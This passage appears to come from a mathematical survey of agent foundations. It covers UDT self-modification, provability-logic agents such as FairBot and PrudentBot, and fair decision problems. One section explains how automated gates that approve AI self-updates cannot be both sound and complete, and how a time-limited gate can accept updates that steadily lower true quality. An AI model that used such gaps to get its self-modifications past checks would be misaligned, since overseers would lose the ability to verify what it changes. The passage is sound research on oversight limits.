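Their first result is about UDT1.1, which chooses a whole table of actions at once. Any table that includes self-modification has an equivalent without it. To construct the equivalent, we replace each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside, and write the answers it would have forced directly into the table. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two tables have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying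 because a single calculation settles every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want an agent to be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

UDT1.0, the earlier version that chooses each action separately, is more realistic in this respect, but it sometimes has a good reason to modify itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button on each of two occasions and knows which occasion it is. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it will press red on the other occasion, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so it presses red. If it could press green and force its other choice to be green, it would get $10.

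They prove that UDT1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself if several conditions hold:

- A self-modification can change only one entry in the table, and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing an answer is worth exactly as much as giving that answer anyway.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together, which excludes cases like the two buttons.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT1.0 later, though it need not know what it will do.
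- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best answer it could force now.

Under these conditions, forcing a later answer can't be worth more than leaving the choice to the later self. The proof relies heavily on the last condition, which Demski and colleagues acknowledge is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradoxes. Demski and colleagues describe the results as mathematical sketches. The theorems avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem by making assumptions about the agent's confidence in itself, and it isn't yet clear which realistic agents could satisfy them.

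### A gate for updates

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic test can reliably approve updates to a program. They have in mind AI systems that propose changes to their own code or prompts, where a test suite, reward model or automated reviewer decides which to accept. They call the test a *gate*, a program V(p, q) that always halts and either accepts or rejects replacing program p with program q. A *sound* gate accepts only improvements, and a *complete* gate accepts every improvement.

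No gate V is both sound and complete, even for a very simple measure of quality. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program that is no better than p, so it is not sound. If it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

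It is impossible in general to find a single improvement in a list of proposals, even though this looks easier than judging every proposal. Suppose a search program must return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. The list can start with a program q that runs the search and outputs 0 if the search returns q, and 1 otherwise. Every other entry is p. If the search returns q, q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search returns anything else, q outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

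Tossing coins doesn't help a gate that always halts, however the coins land, and errs with probability at most 1/3 on every input. An ordinary program could go through all possible coin sequences, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an attacker from finding q, but q still exists.

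Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem and that the techniques are classical. The result assumes that the gate is fully automatic and gives an answer in every case. It also assumes that the proposals can be arbitrary programs with no time limit, and that their score depends only on their behaviour. Finally, the gate has to be right about every proposal, because a gate can be sound just by rejecting everything or complete just by accepting everything.

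The Gödel machine is a more useful example of a sound gate, provided that its axioms are true. It can't be complete, because some programs never halt but can't be proved non-halting from its axioms. Replacing such a program with "return 1" improves the simple score, but the machine can't prove this. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires proofs misses infinitely many improvements.

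Time limits restore both guarantees, but for a different score. Suppose a program must output 1 within T steps, and there are only finitely many proposals, each of which must also be produced within a time limit. The search can then run every proposal for T steps and return the first that improves on p. The program q no longer causes trouble, because the search takes more than T steps, so q can't run it and still answer in time.

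A gate with a time limit can still approve a series of harmful updates. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, each new program answers one more task quickly but solves one fewer task overall. With six tasks, the series looks like this.

| Program | Solved quickly | Solved too slowly for the test | Failed | Score on the test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
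| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of the programs refers to the gate or contains code to deceive it. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how quickly the true score can fall if the source of the proposals adapts to the timing of the longer tests.

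## Agents whose behaviour towards each other can be computed with provability logic

No method can predict what every program will do or find the best reply to every opponent. Both results depend on allowing programs to run any computation before they move. If every program in the game instead bases its move only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour, a short calculation gives the outcome of any match between two of them, even though the programs themselves may search through infinitely many proofs.

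Barasz and colleagues developed this idea for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their two simplest programs are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. If FairBot actually searched for this proof, it would run forever against DefectBot, because no such proof exists. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, therefore give the programs an oracle that reports whether a sentence has a proof, and FairBot defects if there is none. Nobody can run programs that use this oracle, so their matches are worked out by logic instead, as Arbital's *Modal combat* explains.

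FairBot is *unexploitable*, which means that no opponent can get the payoff of 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and everything PA proves is true.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI Safety* that this circularity seems to leave no starting point for an actual proof.

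When a FairBot meets an exact copy of itself, one application of Löb's theorem to the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" proves that they cooperate. The longer proof below covers two FairBots written by different people and doesn't assume that they act alike. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following lines.

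1. □B → A, from the text of FairBot₁.
2. □A → B, from the text of FairBot₂.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" is easy to extend to a proof of either half.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves both A and B. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages, since the proof uses only the conditions under which they cooperate. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as PA can verify that each system proves everything PA proves. Barasz and colleagues point out that this works even for systems that contradict each other, such as PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent" and PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". But a FairBot that uses the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is no longer safe. Suppose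 its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The opponent defects, but the false axiom implies that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Suppose we reverse FairBot, so that the program cooperates by default and defects exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Exchanging "cooperates" and "defects" in the five lines then proves that two of these programs defect against each other. In both cases, the programs take the action that a proof triggers instead of their default.

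Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. Each owner earns 2, and could earn more only by getting 3 from the other FairBot, which is impossible. The owners don't have to agree on a program text beforehand, unlike the owners of two CliqueBots.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues respond to the idea that this is decent behaviour towards a trusting opponent by arguing that many situations look like a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot without anyone feeling an obligation to cooperate. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold would rather stay at home than go out and infect friends, which would help the virus spread. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but almost certainly won't. The payoffs may have the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always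 cooperates by staying mild, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. They add that things would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do.

They therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates exactly when its opponent passes two tests:

- **Cooperation test:** PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

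PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. Like FairBot, PrudentBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

The DefectBot test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Since DefectBot always defects, PA would prove that it cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. The statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that statement, but PA+1 can, using its extra axiom.

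If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot would fail the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot would defect against it. PrudentBot would defect against copies of itself for the same reason. When PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the DefectBot test, both FairBot and PrudentBot pass, and PA can prove that they do. Only the cooperation test remains, so PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if PA proves that the other does. This is the same situation as with two FairBots, so they cooperate, as do two PrudentBots.

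### Programs as formulas

All four programs can be described simply with the box. Let p stand for "the opponent cooperates with this program", and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true, and ⊥ for a contradiction.

| Program | Formula for when it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ |
| DefectBot | ⊥ |
| FairBot | □p |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) |

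The last part of PrudentBot's formula is the DefectBot test. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that its own consistency, ¬□⊥, implies the sentence, so □ can express provability in both systems.

A *modal agent* is an agent whose move is given by a formula of this kind. Each letter in the formula must be inside a box and stands for the opponent's move towards either the agent itself or one of a finite number of simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues define "simpler" by giving each agent a rank. An agent of rank 0 refers to no other agent, and an agent of rank k refers only to agents of lower rank, so the references come to an end. FairBot has rank 0, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

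PrudentBot needs its reference to DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any agent of rank 0 that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. The formula of such an agent X contains only the letter p. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify this proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, which means that p is provably true. Against CooperateBot, p is provably true as well. The formula therefore has the same value against both opponents, so X cooperates with both.

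Because every letter must be inside a box, an agent responds to what is provable about its opponent's move rather than to the move itself. Without this requirement, a match may have no outcome, or several. If two programs both follow the rule "do what the opponent does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If one follows this rule and the other follows "do the opposite of what the opponent does", no pair of moves satisfies both. For this reason, Barasz and colleagues reject an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge that looks for consistent pairs of moves.

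### The logic GL and its fixed points

The logic of the box is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, GL contains every tautology of ordinary propositional logic and two further kinds of axiom:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

It has two rules of inference: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. The axiom □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem written as a single formula. Löb's condition □A → □□A need not be an axiom, because it follows from the others.

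If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. Robert Solovay proved the converse: if PA proves every such sentence, GL proves the formula. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) calls this the most important result in the field and presents a computer-checked proof of it. GL therefore captures everything that PA can prove about the box in this simple language, so one can reason about modal agents without writing out any arithmetic.

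The outcome of a match depends on the *fixed-point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Let φ(p) be a formula in which p occurs only inside boxes.

- **Existence:** there is a formula ψ that doesn't contain p, and whose other letters all occur in φ(p), such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ).
- **Uniqueness:** if χ is another formula for which GL proves χ ↔ φ(χ), then GL proves ψ ↔ χ.

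The theorem solves equations in which a sentence refers to its own provability.

| Equation | Solution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | Henkin's sentence, "I am provable", is provable |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence, "I am not provable", is equivalent to the consistency of PA |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | "My negation is provable" is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA |

A match between two agents X and Y gives an equation of the same type. Let x be "X cooperates with Y" and y be "Y cooperates with X". X's formula defines x in terms of y, and Y's formula defines y in terms of x. Both may also mention matches with simpler agents, but one can solve those first. Substituting the formula for y into the formula for x gives an equation whose only unknown is x, and x appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes. For two FairBots, x ↔ □y and y ↔ □x, so x ↔ □□x. The solution is ⊤, which means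 they cooperate.

This equation has a solution that contains no letters, by the existence clause. PA proves that the actual sentence "X cooperates with Y" is equivalent to that solution, by the uniqueness clause. Each pair of modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome, which depends on their formulas and on nothing else in their code.

### Computing a match on a chain of worlds

One can find out whether a solution such as □□⊥ is true by evaluating it on a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within each world, "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings, while □φ holds at a world exactly when φ holds at every lower world.

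World 0 has no worlds below it, so every formula that begins with a box holds there, even □⊥. From world 1 onwards □⊥ fails, because ⊥ fails at world 0. So world 0 resembles an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, at world 2 PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't, and so on. In reality all these systems are consistent, so an agent's actual move is the one it makes at every world from some world onwards.

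The full procedure for a match between two modal agents is as follows.

1. List the match and all the matches with simpler agents that it depends on, with the formula for each move.
2. At world 0, count every box as true and compute all the moves.
3. At each new world, keep a box true if it was true at the previous world and the formula inside it held there too. Otherwise count it as false. Then compute the moves again.
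4. Stop when no box has changed between one world and the next. The moves at that point are the actual moves.

The calculation requires no proof search. The circular references cause no difficulty because whether a boxed formula is true at a world depends only on lower worlds. For two FairBots, the calculation takes a few lines of Python.

```
x, y = [], []
for world in range(4):
    new_x, new_y = all(y), all(x)
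    x.append(new_x)
    y.append(new_y)
```

The lists x and y record whether each FairBot cooperates at the worlds computed so far. The function `all` implements the box, and it returns True for an empty list, just as every boxed formula is true at world 0. Every entry in both lists is therefore True.

PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot takes longer to settle. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so p and q are both true, and PrudentBot's formula becomes □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). The part □⊤ is always true, and ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, so PrudentBot cooperates exactly when □□⊥ holds. This formula is true at world 0, where every box is true, and at world 1, because □⊥ is true at world 0. It is false at world 2 and all higher worlds, because □⊥ is false at world 1, so PrudentBot actually defects.

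The table shows this match and three others, with the move of the first-named program first.

| Match | Formula for the first program | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with FairBot | □y | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot with DefectBot | □⊥ | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot with FairBot | □y ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
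| PrudentBot with CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |

In PrudentBot's match with FairBot, q stands for "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", which is equivalent to □⊥ by the row above. The DefectBot test then requires only that a tautology be provable, so it holds at every world.

The method also determines the outcome when "do the same" plays "do the opposite" and both programs act on proofs. The first program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the second cooperates, so x ↔ □y. The second cooperates exactly when PA proves that the first defects, so y ↔ □¬x. Both cooperate at world 0, only the first cooperates at world 1, and both defect from world 2 onwards. The second program defects even though the first also defects, because PA can't prove that the first defects.

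### Why the settled value is the actual move

The formula □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. It holds exactly at the worlds below n, and its negation is the strongest of the extra axioms of PA+n. If a formula φ without letters holds at world n and every higher world, then "□ⁿ⊥ or φ" holds at every world in the chain.

Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves every formula that holds at all worlds in all finite trees, where worlds can branch. In a tree, □φ holds at a world when φ holds at all the worlds that come after it along any branch. The value of a formula without letters at a world depends only on the length of the longest path that continues from there, so it is the same as the value at the world with that number in the chain. GL therefore proves "□ⁿ⊥ or φ", and so PA proves it too.

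PA+n has ¬□ⁿ⊥ as an axiom, so it proves φ. Since the axioms of PA+n are all true, φ is true. If an agent settles on defection, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

The world at which a result settles also determines how strong a system is needed to prove it. Mutual cooperation between two FairBots settles at world 0, so PA proves it. FairBot's defection against DefectBot settles at world 1 and requires PA+1, and PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot settles at world 2 and requires PA+2. By Solovay's theorem, no weaker system in the series is enough for any of them.

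This matters for the design of PrudentBot. Suppose an opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that the other player cooperates, written □□p. Against DefectBot this opponent's formula is □□⊥, so it defects only from world 2 onwards, and PA+1 can't prove that it defects. It therefore fails PrudentBot's DefectBot test, the two programs defect against each other, and each owner gets 1. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for that test, they would cooperate and each owner would get 2. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system for the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. The cooperation test would still protect it from exploitation.

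### How long the calculation takes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that deciding whether GL proves a given formula is PSPACE-complete. This result concerns formulas with letters that can stand for any sentence. A method for deciding such formulas has to cover trees in which each letter may be true at some worlds and false at others, and even a short formula can have a huge number of combinations to rule out.

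Matches between modal agents are an easier case. Their formulas contain letters, but each letter stands for a move with its own formula, so its value at every world is fixed. The chain of worlds is therefore enough, and one can show directly that the procedure takes polynomial time.

Suppose the formulas for a match contain m boxes in total. Every box is true at world 0, and a box that has become false stays false, so each box changes at most once. The truth values of the boxes at one world determine those at the next, so if no box changes in one step, none will change later. Therefore at most m steps involve a change, and all the moves have settled by world m. Evaluating the formulas at one world takes time proportional to their total length s, so the whole calculation takes time roughly proportional to m·s. For formulas with 10,000 symbols and 100 boxes, this is about a million elementary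 operations.

The matches with simpler agents don't change this conclusion. Let *a* be the number of simpler agents that X refers to, directly or through other agents, and let *b* be the same number for Y. Then there are at most (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) matches to compute. For two PrudentBots, there are at most four matches, since each PrudentBot refers only to DefectBot.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program in the language Haskell that Barasz and colleagues (2014) used to work out matches between reasonably simple modal agents. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the program as efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that A. M. Berns has formalised the 2014 paper's modal agents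 in Lean, a programming language in which the computer checks every step of a proof. Berns's version, like the original, puts no limit on the length of the agents' proofs, and it has no evaluator for running the agents.

### Choosing a program from a list

A programmer who knows which modal agents the others have submitted can compare a finite list of candidate programs exactly. The table below shows the row player's payoffs for the four programs above, and the last column gives the average if each of the four opponents is equally likely.

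| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot earns the highest possible payoff against each of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and itself. CooperateBot and DefectBot make the same move against everyone, so the best reply to either is to defect. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, so no program can get more than 2 from either. PrudentBot is therefore the best choice against any mixture of the four, although it can do worse than a rival program against other modal opponents.

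Spurious proofs don't mislead these programs about the payoffs of their own actions, because the programs never search for proofs about those payoffs. FairBot follows a fixed rule about its opponent's move, without trying to prove that cooperating is worth 2. The programmer compares the payoffs instead, by calculating what each rule would lead to. But this means someone has to choose the rule before the match, and FairBot will keep cooperating with CooperateBot however much it loses by doing so.

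### What the restriction leaves out

Modal agents can't compare code. If PA proves that two opponents always make the same moves, every modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with one renamed variable, so it isn't a modal agent. The opponent Q, which searches the other player's text for the record of a halting run, isn't one either, because adding such a record to that text as a comment changes Q's move without changing the other player's behaviour.

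The halting problem arises again if programs may run arbitrary computations before they move. Suppose an opponent cooperates if a program M halts and defects otherwise. An algorithm that always produced a correct modal formula for such an opponent would let us decide whether M halts, because we could evaluate the formula on the chain of worlds. So no algorithm can extract the formulas that the calculation needs from every program text. A player who receives only the text has to recognise that it implements a certain formula, and by Rice's theorem no test does this correctly for all programs.

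Modal formulas also cannot express rules about all possible agents, since each formula can mention only a finite number of them. For example, a program might cooperate with any opponent that provably cooperates with it and that provably no program can exploit. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem whether there is a tractable way to study agents with such rules.

They are also cautious about what their theorems imply for real players. They regard the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial, and they don't claim that intelligent, rational agents will always cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In their view, people's ability to read one another is sometimes impressive but has very little in common with how modal agents do it. They think governments and companies may be closer to the model, but they don't consider it straightforward to apply the results to them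 either.

The calculation also ignores how much computing it takes to find the proofs. An observer can work out the outcome quickly, but that outcome is what the agents would do if they could search through all proofs. Andrew Critch therefore calls modal agents "non-computable logical entities" in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). A FairBot on a real computer has to stop searching at some point, and even when PA proves mutual cooperation, the proof may be too long for the computer ever to check. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for searches with suitable limits, but in 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell still listed the existence of a version of PrudentBot with a limited search as an open problem.

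## Whether any procedure is best on every fair problem

PrudentBot does as well as any program can against four particular opponents. No program does this against every opponent. For any program X, Barasz and colleagues define an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while any other program that defects gets 3.

Reading the opponent's code doesn't help X, because the opponent defects whatever X does. Adding a comment to X would change this opponent's move, but another opponent singles out the commented version in the same way. This case differs from that of Q, the opponent that looks for a record of a halting run, where no algorithm could find the best reply. Here anyone who knows X can immediately write a best reply, although X itself is not one.

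### Machines that have to predict each other

Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, studied Turing machines that receive all the relevant information about a game and then must play it. The main result is that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice.

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or their own right. They pass safely only if they make the same choice. Suppose that a program R is meant to read any opponent's text and make the same choice as that opponent. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an opponent M that obtains its own text, runs R on it and makes the opposite choice. If R gives an answer, the two choices differ and the drivers do not pass safely.

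M also drives badly, since it crashes whenever it meets R. Limiting R to sensible opponents would not solve the problem, because Anderlini's result also holds when all the machines under consideration optimise economically. Anderlini attributes the results to the fact that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational.

*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) gives a more positive result for two players who know each other's algorithms. They can play rationally when the games are limited to a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents to those whose algorithms are also rational, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

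The drivers illustrate this. M runs R whichever opponent it meets, so it always makes the same choice. If that choice is "left", the program "return left" always plays correctly on the domain that contains only M. Every R has an M of this kind, and each such M has a one-line program that plays correctly against it, but no single program plays correctly against all of them. Repeated games can be worse. Nachbar and Zame showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

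### What makes a problem fair

One could reply that a problem designed to punish a particular program is unfair and shows nothing about the program's quality. The pseudonymous drnickbone examines this reply in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which concerns *timeless decision theory* (TDT), a relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the post, a problem is fair if it is extensional, meaning that the reward depends only on the agent's choices in that problem.

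A version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega leaves the second box empty for any agent that runs TDT is clearly unfair. One could design a similar problem to favour any theory. A commenter on the post imagines "Alphabetic Decision Theory", which chooses the option whose description comes first alphabetically. Omega could pay $1,000 to agents that follow this theory and torture all others for a year, but that wouldn't make it a good theory.

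The opponent that singles out X isn't extensional either, because it treats X differently from a program that behaves just like X. The driver M is extensional, because it keeps to the same side whoever it meets, so the payoff depends only on the other driver's choice. The reply therefore removes the first impossibility but not the one with the drivers.

Benja Fallenstein made the definition exact in the provability logic GL. In a *modal decision problem*, a formula for each possible outcome gives the conditions for that outcome in terms of the agent's action. Write P(a) for the outcome if the agent's action is a. The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

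(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

That is, GL proves that any two agents with the same action get the same outcome. This always holds if the letters for the agent's action occur only outside boxes, because the condition is then a tautology of ordinary logic. In such a problem, the universe program runs the agent and uses the result.

A universe program whose result depends on what PA can *prove* about the agent may not meet the condition. Suppose a predictor fills a box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. One agent takes one box unconditionally, and another takes one box if PA is consistent. Both take one box, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove this about the second agent, so the predictor leaves that agent's box empty.

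### A fair problem that a given procedure fails

The post's first fair problem changes one line of the Newcomb program so that Omega simulates a TDT agent instead of predicting the agent that is choosing. Let T be the TDT procedure, and let U() obtain its own text by quining.

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if T(text_of_U) == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

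A TDT agent can prove that it will make the same choice as the simulated agent. It therefore expects $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent takes one box, so it can take both and get $1,001,000. If the box with $1,000 held nearly $1,000,000 instead, the other agents would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

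The TDT agent can't do better by resolving to take both boxes. The simulated agent would resolve to do the same, so the second box would be empty and the TDT agent would get 1,000.

Some commenters suggested using small differences between programs. Suppose Alice and Bob are two copies of TDT that differ only in a code comment giving their name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob can detect that its code differs from Alice's and take both boxes. But Alice does no better than before, and Omega could simulate Bob in the next problem. If copies of TDT treated each other as unrelated because of a code comment, they might also stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, like two CliqueBots with different variable names.

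The same idea works against any decision procedure T that always gives an answer. The resulting problem is called the *evil problem* for T, and its universe program does the following:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs T on that text. Call the resulting action b.
3. It runs the agent. Call the agent's action a.
4. It pays 1 if a and b are the same, and 2 if they differ.

Because b doesn't depend on which agent is playing, every agent gets 1 for b and 2 for any other action, so the problem is extensional. An agent that uses T takes b and gets 1, while a one-line program that always takes a different action gets 2. This shows that every procedure does worse than some very simple program on at least one fair problem. The argument has the same form as the earlier proof that no algorithm B always returns a best action.

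Randomizing doesn't solve the problem either. In the post's second example, Omega offers ten boxes and lets the agent take one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest, which is the TDT agent's chance of winning, is at most 10%. The TDT agent reaches 10% by choosing each box with equal probability, but the money is then in box 1, and any other agent can get it by taking that box. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be at most 0.1%.

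Fallenstein's version in GL shows that lack of computing time doesn't cause the failure. A *modal decision procedure* has a formula for each action, and GL proves that exactly one of these formulas is true, though not always which one. The letters in the formulas stand for outcomes and occur only inside boxes, because the agent reasons about the universe without running it. By the fixed-point theorem, each modal procedure takes exactly one action in each modal problem.

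In the evil problem for a modal procedure T, let a be the agent's action and b be T's action. The higher payoff has the formula ¬(a ↔ b), and the lower payoff has a ↔ b. When T is playing, a and b are the same, so the higher payoff is equivalent to ⊥ and the lower one to ⊤. So b is what T does when the lower payoff is certain, which can be computed from T's formulas. The problem is provably extensional because a occurs only outside boxes. T still gets the lower payoff, even though it may use an oracle for proofs of unlimited length.

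### Whether the loser has made a mistake

An agent can get less than another without having chosen badly. In a variant from the post's comments, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). It fills the second box if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both. The second box is full half the time, so on average the TDT agent gets 500,000 and the CDT agent gets 501,000.

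Omega treats the two theories equally here, and CDT still does better. But an agent using either theory would gain by taking one box, whatever an agent using the other theory does.

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| **Takes both boxes** | 501,000 | 1,000 |

The difference between the rows is 499,000 in both columns. By taking both boxes, CDT lowers its own average and lowers TDT's slightly more.

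Fallenstein distinguishes two questions: whether a different agent would have got more, and whether this agent would have got more by acting differently. In the evil problem, a different agent would have got more, but it seems that T would not have got more by acting differently. If T returned a different action, the universe program's run of T would return that action too, and the payoff would still be 1. On this view, T has made no mistake, although a programmer who knew that the agent would face this problem should still choose another program.

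### Telling the loser what its rival knows

Paul Christiano replied differently, arguing that to beat T in this way, a rival has to work out what T does and then do something else, so it has to think for longer than T. It isn't surprising that an agent with 11 years to think can beat one with 10. He therefore proposed a weaker standard, that T should do as well as its rival once T is told what the rival decides.

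The reply also applies to the one-line program that wins on the evil problem. The program does no reasoning, but someone had to choose it, and choosing correctly between "return 1" and "return 2" requires knowing b. The program "return 2" wins if b is 1 and gets the lower payoff if b is 2.

In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein turned Christiano's suggestion into a theorem about *modal UDT*, a procedure that Vladimir Slepnev devised. Modal UDT is the proof search described earlier, written in GL. For each outcome, from best to worst, it checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

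**Theorem.** Let S be any modal decision procedure and P any provably extensional modal problem. Suppose that modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus a true axiom, and that this extended system proves which action S takes in P and which outcome S gets. Then modal UDT gets an outcome at least as good as S does.

To prove this, suppose S takes action i and gets outcome j. The problem is provably extensional, so the system also proves that modal UDT gets j if it takes i. The search therefore stops at this pair, unless it has stopped at an earlier one. The search runs from the best outcome to the worst, so any earlier pair has an outcome at least as good as j. Everything the system proves is true, so modal UDT gets the outcome in the pair where it stops.

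The agent must be able to prove both S's action and S's outcome. Christiano mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which knowing only the action isn't enough. The second box is full if a UDT agent takes one box after learning that the CDT agent takes both. The UDT agent still has reason to take one box after learning what the CDT agent does, so it gets 1,000,000, while the CDT agent gets 1,001,000.

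Now suppose Omega also told the UDT agent that the CDT agent gets 1,001,000. If the UDT agent knew the problem was fair, it would conclude that it could get the same amount, so it would take both boxes. But the simulated UDT agent would receive the same message and take both boxes too, which would leave the second box empty and make the message false. A true message about the rival's payoff can thus help an agent when the problem is evil for the version of the agent that doesn't receive the message. If the problem simulates the version that does receive it, there may be no true message that helps.

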